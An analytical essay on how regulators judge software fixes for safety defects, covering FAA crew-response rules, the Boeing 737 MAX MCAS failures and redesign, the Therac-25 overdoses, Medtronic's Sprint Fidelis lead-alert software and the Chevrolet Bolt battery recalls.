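Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer whose safety analysis relies on the crew to respond to a failure should verify that the aircraft gives a signal, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human performance specialists, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests.

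The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the signs of the failure are recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the crew's response as successful. This assumption can determine whether a fault is acceptable. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and kills everyone on board unless the pilots respond within a few seconds. If they fail to do so one time in 100, the fault causes a fatal accident every 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. If the analysis assumes that they always respond, the same fault may count as major instead of catastrophic, and its rate is acceptable.

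To limit this risk, the 2024 guidance recommends that manufacturers consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and that they not use crew action as a substitute for proper design. It also emphasizes documenting pilot response times, following a 2020 instruction from Congress. After the 737 MAX accidents, FAA (2020) went further for that aircraft and required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

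That is also the safer rule for other products. Airline pilots train for emergencies and usually have a colleague beside them, while a Onewheel rider who feels the warning buzz may have no training and no time to react.

### Equivalent level of safety

Sometimes a software remedy does not meet the letter of a rule, perhaps because the rule's drafters had a mechanical part in mind. Section 21.21 of title 14 lets the FAA approve the design anyway if other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. For example, a manufacturer might replace a required mechanical stop with a software limit and an independent monitor. The manufacturer must show that the new design is as safe as one that complies with the rule, not just safer than the flawed machine.

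This differs from a special condition, which the FAA writes when a design has a novel or unusual feature that the rules do not adequately cover. Before the 2024 revision, the FAA used both for new flight-control technology. The section on wing loads, for instance, largely codified the special conditions that the FAA had applied to individual aircraft for more than 20 years.

Both tools stop old rules from blocking a better design. They also leave more to the judgment of the regulator's engineers, who must compare two quite different approaches to safety, often using the manufacturer's own data.

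### Does meeting every rule show that a product is safe?

Regulators have good reasons to judge designs by written rules. The FAA argues that consistent rules give manufacturers predictability and make hazards less likely to fall into gaps between the requirements for different systems. Rules that match those of other authorities also spare manufacturers from proving the same design safe in two different ways. Rules preserve lessons from past accidents, and several parts of the 2024 revision respond to recommendations from US accident investigators. Rules also protect the regulator, because a company can dispute an engineer's unease more easily than a requirement it has plainly failed to meet.

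The main objection is that nobody can write a rule for a hazard they have not foreseen. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, credited the existing process with an exemplary safety record. But the panel's chair warned that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". He wanted hazards removed or reduced through design, with less reliance on pilots.

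The FAA's account of the 2024 revision supports the panel. The agency acknowledged that its previous rules allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophe. An advisory group recommended consistent requirements in 2010, and EASA adopted them in 2020. Until the FAA acted in 2024, a manufacturer could comply fully with the US rule and still leave this danger in its aircraft. Cars have the same problem. Toyota said the GX 460 had met the federal stability-control standard before Consumer Reports made it slide.

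The FAA decides case by case how a modified aircraft must comply, depending on the rules that applied to the original approval and the extent of the change. A software remedy for an old aircraft may therefore be judged under an older version of the rules, although the manufacturer must at least reassess how the change affects the original safety analysis.

Treating the rules as a minimum and then looking for hazards they miss is more sensible than replacing them with a general judgment about safety, which would make decisions less predictable without helping anyone foresee hazards better. Under Section 21.21, the FAA must already find, before approving an aircraft, that it complies with the rules and, separately, that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe.

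That second finding lets the FAA refuse a fully compliant design, but only if somebody notices the danger. The manufacturer's classification of each failure largely determines how closely anyone examines the software. If the manufacturer wrongly classes a catastrophic failure as major, the software may never get the scrutiny that would expose the mistake.

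## The Boeing 737 MAX: software in place of an airframe change, and its second approval

In its safety analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing wrongly classed a malfunction of MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, as hazardous, one grade below catastrophic. False activations of MCAS then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In November 2020 the FAA let it fly again with the same airframe and rewritten software. This was the second time the agency had accepted software in place of an airframe change on the aircraft, and it published much more of its reasoning than it had the first time.

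### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is the fourth generation of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. The FAA explained that at high angles of attack, as in a very tight turn or near a stall, the engines make the control column lighter to pull. FAA rules require the pull to get heavier as the angle increases, because the extra force discourages a pilot from pulling into a stall, where the wing loses much of its lift.

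Boeing could in principle have changed the airframe until it met the rules, but it added MCAS to the flight control software instead. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that carries the elevator on its rear edge. Pilots normally tilt the whole stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to hold a steady force on the column. At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilts it to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up.

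MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had fully understood this, and that the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it.

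MCAS was originally meant to correct the MAX's handling at high speed, where the aircraft's aerodynamics put it at risk of failing the maneuvering rules. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speed because the aircraft's stall behavior was unacceptable with only the older speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer as airspeed changes. Before Boeing implemented MCAS, engineers had identified a possible tendency to pitch up near the stall with the flaps retracted.

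Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so extending MCAS to low speeds required larger movements. MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, which takes about nine seconds. The panel's chair described the result as "a much more aggressive system". Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update its safety analysis when it added the low-speed commands. The panel found no documented risk or failure analysis of the later software versions, including the one the FAA certified. A description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft pilot manual in early 2016, at about the time of the extension.

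The gap was easier to miss because the approval process for modified aircraft focused on what Boeing had changed and what those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review even though MCAS had made a sensor failure far more dangerous. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine any part that can affect what has changed.

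The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorized to make findings on the agency's behalf. These employees belonged to a Boeing organization of about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### How one sensor could overpower the pilots

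A single false reading could make the original MCAS act again and again:

1. An angle-of-attack sensor sends a reading that is far too high. MCAS uses only that sensor, so it has no second reading for comparison.
2. If the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, MCAS tilts the stabilizer nose-down.
3. The pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which override MCAS and move the stabilizer back.
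4. The pilot releases the switches, which resets MCAS. Five seconds later, because the reading is still high, MCAS commands another movement of the same size from wherever the stabilizer now is.
5. The cycle repeats until the pilot cuts power to the trim motor or the reading returns to normal.

MCAS limited how far each command could move the stabilizer, but not how far repeated commands could move it in total. Suppose each command moves the stabilizer 2.5° and the pilot reverses only 1.5° of that. After four cycles the stabilizer is 4° out of position, and if the cycles continue, the elevator eventually cannot compensate.

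Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it interrupts a nose-down stabilizer command. The FAA explained that MCAS has to disable this feature briefly to work, since pilots usually reach a high angle of attack by pulling back.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had just installed a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated, and on the previous flight its readings had differed from the other sensor's by 21°. During the accident flight, MCAS activated repeatedly and the first officer did not trim back far enough. The flight recorder registered a control force of 103 pounds, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. Several other alerts were distracting the pilots. The alert that would have shown that the two sensors disagreed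 worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, because Boeing had mistakenly linked the alert to the gauge in the display software.

### The four-second assumption and the factor of a thousand

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false MCAS activation. FAA guidance for flight tests commonly allowed a pilot one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seemed to treat those figures as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. At 0.27° per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08° in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. A pilot who took 10 seconds could face the full 2.5°.

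The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to abnormal events they expected. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects neither the fault nor the alarms it triggers.

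Boeing also assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that crews would return the aircraft to trim after each activation, and it concluded that several activations were no worse than one. But its analysis did not adequately consider the other cockpit effects of a failed sensor, such as warnings that could distract the crew from the moving stabilizer.

The panel also disputed the probability calculation. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a hazardous failure, Boeing's analysis multiplied the system's failure rate by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in an unusual part of its permitted range. With that factor, a system failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour was low enough to meet the limit. The factor came from guidance that the panel believed was meant for choosing flight tests, not for proving that a system was safe enough.

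Multiplying by 10⁻³ is reasonable only if the failure is much less dangerous in ordinary flight. That is plausible for the loss of MCAS, since the aircraft needs it only at high angles of attack. But a false reading can trigger MCAS at any angle, and both accident flights were routine departures.

### The interim procedure and the second crash

Indonesian investigators shared their analysis of the Lion Air flight recorder with the FAA on November 4, 2018, and the agency assessed the risk the next day. On November 7 it issued emergency airworthiness directive 2018-23-51, whose revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer included switching off the trim motor. The FAA also told Boeing to work on the software.

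The FAA had some evidence for the procedure. On the flight immediately before the accident, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and continued to their destination. The agency concluded that an average crew with no warning could diagnose the problem and handle it with existing procedures. One crew's success was weak support for that conclusion, given that the next crew had failed.

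In a December 2018 risk analysis, which a congressional committee released a year later, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, when satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested a link with the Lion Air crash.

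Like the original design, the interim procedure depended on pilots recognizing the fault and responding correctly. There was already reason to doubt that a new procedure would be enough. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin-altitude horn sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recounted that an FAA inspector was later aboard a major US airline's 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually added a briefing before the first flight of each day.

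Panel members suggested similar briefings for emergency procedures ordered after a fatal crash. They also suggested that the FAA tolerate only 10 to 25 percent of the risk it normally accepts while a fleet awaits a fix after such a crash.

### What the FAA required in 2020

Boeing's early work after the crashes concentrated on when MCAS would activate and reset. As testing continued, the FAA widened the review to the whole speed trim system and identified seven safety issues:

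| Safety issue | Software correction | Other correction |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Computers compare two sensors and disable MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time | None |
| MCAS repeated its commands | One activation for each high-angle event; using the trim switches no longer resets it | None |
| Commands could add up | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator to control the aircraft | None |
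| Crews could not manage the failure | The three changes above | Eight new or revised procedures, plus training |
| The sensor-disagreement alert did not always work | New display software activates it on every MAX | None |
| A computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands | None |
| Repair and maintenance missed a miscalibrated sensor | None | An independent check after sensor repairs, and a sensor test on every aircraft before it returned to service |

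Airworthiness directive 2020-24-02 made most of these corrections compulsory. Operators also had to separate certain trim wires, because the review had found that the existing layout broke the FAA's wiring rules. Both flight control computers had to be working before an aircraft could leave with passengers. The FAA set pilot training requirements separately, including time in a full flight simulator.

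If a bird breaks the vane off a sensor, a counterweight inside the sensor drops and the reading jumps. The old software would have acted on that reading, but the new software disables the speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.

However, a sensor failure does not always switch MCAS off. The FAA acknowledged that if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS stays available using the other. If the remaining sensor then gave a false high reading, MCAS would activate. The agency considered this sequence extremely improbable but tested it anyway. MCAS would act only once, and the pilots could keep control with the column, the trim switches or both. This limit on MCAS matters at least as much as the second sensor, because it protects the aircraft even when the comparison between sensors fails.

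The review also found hazards that had played no known part in the crashes. Simulator testing showed that a fault inside a flight control computer could move the stabilizer and require a timely response from the pilots. This finding led to the cross-check between computers. A review limited to the accident sequence might have missed both that fault and the wiring problem.

### The evidence for the second approval

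The FAA's review took more than 22 months and over 60,000 staff hours, and more than 40 people worked on it full time. This time the agency delegated none of the approval decisions to Boeing. The FAA says it carried out about 50 hours of flight or simulator tests itself and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing, about 80 times as much.

That ratio is normal for aircraft certification, where the applicant produces the data and the regulator checks it. But two crashes had exposed errors in Boeing's assumptions, so the choice of tests mattered more than the number of hours.

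To test the assumptions about pilots, the FAA and Boeing put four airline crews in a simulator and presented each with at least four of seven failures. The failures included a sensor reading 40° wrong, a vane breaking off at takeoff and a false trim command from a flight control computer. Nobody told the crews what actions to take, so the trials were much more realistic than a test pilot's countdown. But the trials were few, and even 16 successes in 16 trials would not rule out a failure rate of one in 10. The redesign is easier to trust because safe flight no longer depends on a quick response from the pilots.

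The FAA's joint evaluation with foreign authorities also included airline pilots with varied experience. Boeing could not safely flight-test stalls at the lowest speeds, which an aircraft can reach only at light weight and low altitude, so it relied on analysis for those stalls.

The agency also appointed a board of experts from the FAA, the US Air Force, NASA and a federal transport research center. The FAA members had not worked on the original approval. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the new MCAS compliant and safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA resolved 11 items, including the computer fault found in the simulator and the need to explain an error in one of Boeing's failure analyses. The board confirmed that all 11 were closed.

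The board listed eight more items that could wait until after the aircraft returned to service, and four were still open when it reported. One was a longer-term improvement to how the aircraft ranks an alert about conflicting airspeeds, which could help pilots decide what to do first when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The board let these items wait because they went beyond MCAS and generally also applied to the 737 NG, which had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS.

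### How the aircraft stalls without MCAS

In recommendation 3.4, the Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to examine how the MAX stalls without augmentation. If its behavior was unsafe, the FAA should decide whether the systems that compensated for it were acceptable. The panel thought designing and certifying such systems should start from the aircraft's natural stall behavior.

The panel could not rule out that MCAS and the related systems were acting as stall protection. If they were, a single failure should not have been able to trigger them. Boeing's stall tests had not settled the question. One accepted sign of a stall is that the nose drops and the pilot cannot readily stop it, but the panel thought that MCAS had probably caused the nose drop seen in tests with the flaps and landing gear up. Boeing's pilots had also stopped pulling back on the column once another system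 made it harder to pull, so they might not have pulled hard enough to find out whether they could hold the nose up.

Boeing had done limited tests with the speed trim system off. For the original certification, its pilots flew tightening turns to 1.6 g and continued toward a stall for only one second after the stick shaker began vibrating the control column as a warning. During the panel's review, Boeing's pilots flew turns to about 2 g and found nothing unsafe. Panel members also saw no unsafe behavior when they tried high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS off. These results are reassuring about turns, but recommendation 3.4 concerned stalls.

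The FAA then required a broader set of stall tests. It reported that the aircraft's basic stall characteristics met the rules whether the speed trim system and MCAS were working or off. Its pilots also confirmed in flight that they could continue safely and land after the whole system failed. The agency responded to the panel's third group of recommendations as a whole, without addressing recommendation 3.4 individually. It said that it had evaluated compliance with the stall rule and that Boeing's changes had been flight-tested for stall characteristics, but it gave no measurements.

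EASA went further in public when it cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Its executive director, Patrick Ky, said EASA's flight tests had found the aircraft stable, with no tendency to pitch up even without MCAS. Transport Canada, which had also flown its own tests, approved the aircraft the same month. Its approval implies it accepted how the aircraft behaves after MCAS fails, but that is weaker evidence than a published finding about the stall.

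The regulators' conclusions are hard to reconcile with the panel's account. The FAA has also said that the MAX would not meet its requirements without MCAS, and it listed two stall rules among those that require a heavier pull on the column. The panel had described the stall behavior with only the older system as unacceptable. Most likely, the aircraft without MCAS does not provide the required column force but does not behave dangerously when it stalls. This would fit the FAA's and EASA's findings, though an outsider would need the test data to confirm it.

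EASA and Transport Canada added conditions that the FAA had not. They let crews silence a false stick shaker warning by pulling its circuit breaker, because a column that vibrates for the rest of a flight is a serious distraction. EASA also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches.

### The arguments for a new airframe or a third sensor

The FAA told those who wanted MCAS removed that the aircraft needed MCAS or a comparable system to comply with the handling rules, and that Boeing had not presented an alternative. This is accurate, but it omits the airframe changes that many critics had in mind, such as a larger tail or a different engine position. The rules did not require Boeing to rule out such changes.

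Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to develop criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards. Existing guidance on when a modified aircraft needs a completely new approval focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or the pilots' role. The FAA treated the proposed criteria as a matter for future policy and did not make them a condition of the MAX's return to service.

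As critics say, an aircraft whose shape met the rules would not have needed a system that could push its nose down by mistake. But redesigning the airframe would have taken years and could have introduced new hazards. If the aircraft stalls as safely without the system as the FAA and EASA found, the remaining benefit of a redesign is fairly small. The argument for a redesign was much stronger before Boeing built the first MAX.

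The families of the Flight 302 victims and the British Airline Pilots Association asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which reading is wrong. With a third, it could ignore the reading that differs from the other two and keep MCAS running. The FAA called a third source unnecessary, again because the aircraft can land safely without MCAS.

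The answer is sound for MCAS alone. But a false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker and make the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, and switching off MCAS stops neither. A third source of angle-of-attack data could help the aircraft reject the false reading before it confuses the crew. EASA pressed Boeing for one, and the company agreed to develop it after the MAX returned to service.

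### Later requirements and the MAX 7 and MAX 10

Congress eventually required that improvement on every MAX. In 2020, after the crashes, it had passed a law requiring more modern crew-alerting systems on new airliners, but it gave Boeing until the end of 2022 to get the remaining 737 models approved under the old standard. The short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10 were both likely to miss that deadline and faced costly redesigns unless Congress changed the law, according to Daily Maverick's *Boeing’s 737 Max 10 Approval Will Likely Be Delayed Until Next Summer* (2022). Congress granted an exemption later that year, according to Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system*.

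In return, Boeing had to add what the law calls a safety enhancement. The FAA told operators that this meant a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or the equivalent. The synthetic system calculates the angle from other flight data, so the aircraft can compare the result with the readings from its two vanes. The shut-off gives pilots a purpose-built alternative to pulling the circuit breaker, which EASA and Canada had allowed.

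Bill Quashnock, the 737's deputy chief pilot, said in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that crews currently have to work through an extensive checklist when the angle-of-attack system fails, and that the upgrade would simplify it significantly. This supports the critics' argument that the 2020 software left pilots with too much to do, even though it dealt with MCAS.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, areas where the earlier panel had criticized its knowledge of MCAS. It certified the MAX 10 on October 20, having required the enhanced angle-of-attack system on that model first, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Boeing expects to begin deliveries in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears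 the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

The FAA has also continued to accept some known software shortcomings for a limited time. In 2023 it exempted the MAX 7 from rules on lightning and radiation because a computer that contributes to its stall warnings did not comply, as FlightGlobal's *FAA exempts Max 7 from lightning rules but requires updates by 2027* reported. Boeing had told the agency that a failure could make the rudder oscillate, which the FAA considered catastrophic, but both judged that the failure was not a practical possibility. The exemption barred any MAX 7 from flying after March 1, 2027 without updated software.

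The deadlines for the safety enhancement run from the approval of the MAX 10, as the FAA (2025) had explained in its plan for carrying out the law. From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have the enhancement to receive an airworthiness certificate. Airlines must add it to their existing aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. By then, some of those aircraft will have flown for almost nine years with the software the FAA accepted in 2020.

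## Software that manages a hardware fault left in place

In some products the hazard is a part that may fail, such as a wire that can snap or a battery that can catch fire, whereas nothing in the 737 MAX's airframe was about to break when regulators cleared it to fly with new software. Software cannot repair a faulty part, but it can check for early signs of failure, warn somebody, or limit how people use the product. The maker then replaces the part only in units that seem to need it, as Ford planned to do with fuel injectors that could crack.

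To judge such a remedy, a regulator can compare the risk of leaving the part in place with the risk of replacing it. For an implanted medical part, let p be the chance that it breaks, d the share of breaks that the software catches in time, h the chance that a missed break kills the patient, and r the chance that replacement surgery does. Replacing every part now carries a risk of r per patient. Leaving the parts in and replacing only those that break carries a risk of roughly

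p·r + p·(1 − d)·h

Suppose a part has a 10 percent chance of breaking, the software catches 75 percent of breaks, a missed break has a 5 percent chance of causing harm, and replacing a part has a 1 percent chance of causing harm. Waiting to replace each part until the software detects a break then carries a risk of about 0.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for replacing every part. But if replacement is harmless, waiting is more dangerous unless the software catches every break. In that case, the maker can argue only that replacing every part is too slow or too expensive.

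### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, so firing that beam with the turntable in the wrong position could severely burn a patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

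After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch that reported the turntable's position, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They changed the position signals so that one bad switch could not mislead the computer, and added a software check on the switches. AECL told hospitals that this had reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. The FDA audited the changes, and hospitals returned to normal operation. Canada's radiation regulator also asked for an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

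AECL modified the machine at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that September. In December a patient there received an overdose, but the staff ruled out a malfunction, partly because of the claimed 100,000-fold improvement.

In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses. Each time, the operator had entered X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, the software did not apply the correction to all its settings. In the first accident, the radiation overwhelmed the sensors, and the screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed one key to continue, as she routinely did after such messages, and the machine fired again. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

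AECL told hospitals to remove the key that moved the cursor up and to tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. It declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan, which AECL revised five times:

| Date | AECL's proposal | The FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 13, 1986 | Correct the Tyler error; stop the beam after one excessive pulse, using both software and a separate circuit; no more one-key restarts after faults | Agreed with the direction but asked for software documentation and a test plan |
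| November 12, 1986 | Twelve new software changes and a test plan | Accepted that the changes appeared to correct the Tyler errors; wanted more faults to halt treatment, clearer warnings and rigorous tests of every later change |
| December 22, 1986 | Halt treatment after dose faults; clearer messages; wider tests | Called the plan insufficient after another overdose, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable |
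| March 5, 1987 | Correct the latest error; add a turntable interlock | Found errors in the circuit description and questioned the reliability of the position sensor |
| May 1, 1987 | Further changes after comments from the FDA and hospitals | Approved the plan, subject to final tests and an independent safety analysis |
| July 21, 1987 | Final plan, with several hardware protections | Had already approved it verbally |

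The overdose that changed the FDA's position happened in Yakima on January 17, 1987, and came from a different programming error. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the beam later fired with the turntable in a position meant only for aligning the patient. AECL corrected this by giving the counter a fixed nonzero value.

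This correction was simple and probably right, but the FDA no longer thought correcting known errors was enough. According to Leveson and Turner, an FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. On February 10 the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until AECL had completed an amended plan with a hardware interlock. AECL had announced such an interlock to customers a week earlier, after discussions with the FDA.

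The long negotiation also left patients at risk, because hospitals were still using the machine eight months after the FDA had declared it defective. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the January overdose, but the company had not yet installed them.

The final plan included a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse, a sensor that independently measures the turntable's position, and a device that prevents the beam from firing when the turntable is out of place. A further safety analysis called for 10 hardware changes, including interlocks for two functions because inspectors could not be highly confident in the code. Ed Miller, an FDA official, could not be certain that all the dangerous software errors were gone, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results.

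The Therac-20 is good evidence for Miller's view. It contained the same error that had led to the Tyler deaths, but when students at the University of Chicago triggered it, the hardware kept the beam from turning on, and they only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

### The Sprint Fidelis heart lead

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart through a wire called a lead. When it detects a deadly rhythm, it delivers a shock through the same wire. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads were prone to fracture. A break in the conductor that senses the heartbeat can produce false signals that make the defibrillator repeatedly shock a patient who doesn't need it. A break in the high-voltage conductor can prevent a shock that the patient does need.

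Medtronic stopped distributing the leads in October 2007, after about 268,000 implants. The FDA recorded the cause as device design and told patients that recalling an implant does not always mean removing it.

Removing an old lead can tear the heart or a vein. Medtronic (2007) identified five deaths to which a fracture might have contributed, about 0.002 percent of implants. It compared this with the 1.4 to 7.3 percent of lead extractions that led to death or major surgery. The comparison was uneven, because the second figure included patients who survived and the first covered only the deaths identified so far. The leads also kept breaking. Medtronic (2011) reported that in one model, about 8 percent of men's leads and 11 percent of women's had failed by five years.

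Later evidence still supported leaving sound leads alone. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Research* (2021) describes a registry study by Emily Zeitler and colleagues of 13,144 patients who had a working Fidelis lead, or a working Riata lead, which was also recalled, when doctors replaced their defibrillator's generator. About 4.4 percent of patients died in hospital when doctors extracted the lead, compared with 0.5 percent when doctors added a new lead and left the old one in the body, and 0.07 percent when they kept using the old lead. The extraction patients were younger and had fewer other illnesses, so poor general health is unlikely to explain the difference. But the figures cover only the hospital stay, so they don't capture any later benefit of removal.

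Specialist centers can remove the leads much more safely. HealthDay reported on about 340 Fidelis extractions by experienced operators, with no deaths or major complications. The researchers suggested reconsidering the advice on preventive removal. Even so, 340 operations without a death are compatible with a true death rate of almost 1 percent. Medtronic later counted 13 deaths possibly linked to fractures, four of them associated with extraction.

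In 2008 Medtronic released a software download, the Lead Integrity Alert, for defibrillators already implanted in patients. The FDA had to approve it first, although makers can now get some later changes approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. The software checks the lead for high electrical impedance or implausibly rapid signals. If it finds either, the defibrillator waits longer before delivering a shock and sounds an alert every four hours until a doctor resets it, as DOTmed explained. The longer wait reduces false shocks but could also delay a necessary one.

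Researchers first tested the algorithm on data from 15,970 Fidelis patients, 121 of whom had diagnosed fractures, and on 95 other fractured leads. It gave at least three days' warning before unnecessary shocks in 76 percent of patients, compared with 55 percent for the best impedance monitoring, according to the abstract quoted by the medical blog Dr. Wes (2008). It raised one false alarm for every 372 patient-years, which would have been about 720 a year if it had monitored all 268,000 implanted leads.

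The results in use were weaker, though still good. *Downloadable Software Algorithm Reduces Inappropriate Shocks Caused by Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead Fractures* (2010) compared two groups of 213 patients with confirmed fractures, one with the download and one without. Of the patients with the download, 38 percent received at least one unnecessary shock, compared with 70 percent of those without it. Researchers did not assign the download at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

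A smaller study independent of the manufacturer, *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, found inappropriate shocks in 3 of 35 patients with a lead alert and 16 of 59 without one. Among the patients who were shocked, those with the alert also received fewer shocks. But Relias Media's *Pacemaker Lead Recall* describes a study in which the alert reduced the number of patients shocked but not the number of shocks each of those patients received.

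In *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics* (2022), Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues followed 4,942 patients whose defibrillators had Medtronic's full set of lead alerts. The alerts caught all 48 lead failures. Only 39 percent of alerts came from actual lead failures, but no false alarm led to an unnecessary replacement because a doctor checked each lead before operating.

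Of 25 patients at one Minneapolis center whose defibrillators sounded an alert tone, with or without the new software, eight did not immediately hear or recognize it.

In April 2011 Medtronic strongly recommended the software download for every eligible Fidelis patient and advised against removing leads that showed no sign of fracture. If any part of a lead had fractured, it recommended implanting a new high-voltage lead. Data from a small sample suggested that about 22 percent of high-voltage conductors failed within 21 months after the sensing conductor broke. The software therefore helped identify which patients needed surgery. The FDA ended the recall that June.

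### The Chevrolet Bolt battery

Some Chevrolet Bolts had defective battery modules that could catch fire when the car was charged to full or nearly full. Only some modules were defective, so the problem was closer to a manufacturing fault than a design flaw, and software that could find the bad modules would save General Motors from replacing the good ones.

In 2021 dealers began installing diagnostic software in 2017–2019 Bolts to detect changes in a battery module before problems developed. Green Car Reports noted that GM did not automatically replace cells, whereas Hyundai did for a seemingly similar problem in its Kona Electric. Later that year GM recalled the same model years again, including cars from the earlier recall, according to VehicleFlaws' *Recall 21V560000*. This time owners would get replacement modules.

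While owners waited, GM offered another software package, which capped the charge at 80 percent and let them resume charging indoors overnight. GM told dealers that this was not the final remedy, and its *High Voltage Battery May Melt or Burn* (2021) told them the same about diagnostic software for 2020–2022 cars. A charge cap is a useful interim measure because it keeps the battery out of the condition in which it is most likely to burn, even if the software has not found the defect, but it also reduces the car's range.

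In May 2023 GM changed the final remedy for the newer cars. InsideEVs' *Some 2020-22 Chevy Bolt Owners May Not Get Replacement Batteries* reported that the recall covered 52,417 vehicles. Cars that GM determined might have defective modules would get a new battery pack, and the rest would get new diagnostic software, which GM's *High Voltage Battery May Melt or Burn* (2023) described as the final remedy. The cap on charging was temporary, and GM told dealers to give each owner the approximate mileage at which the limit would return to 100 percent. After that, the owner relied on the software to detect a bad module before it caught fire.

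Electrek (2023) reported that GM did not need NHTSA's approval for the change and that its filing did not explain what had made the change possible. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging how many bad modules the software might miss. If one in 100 of the 52,417 cars had a bad module, about 524 would be affected, and software that found 95 percent of them would leave about 26 at risk of fire. Replacing every battery would have been expensive, but unlike heart surgery, it would not have endangered the owners.

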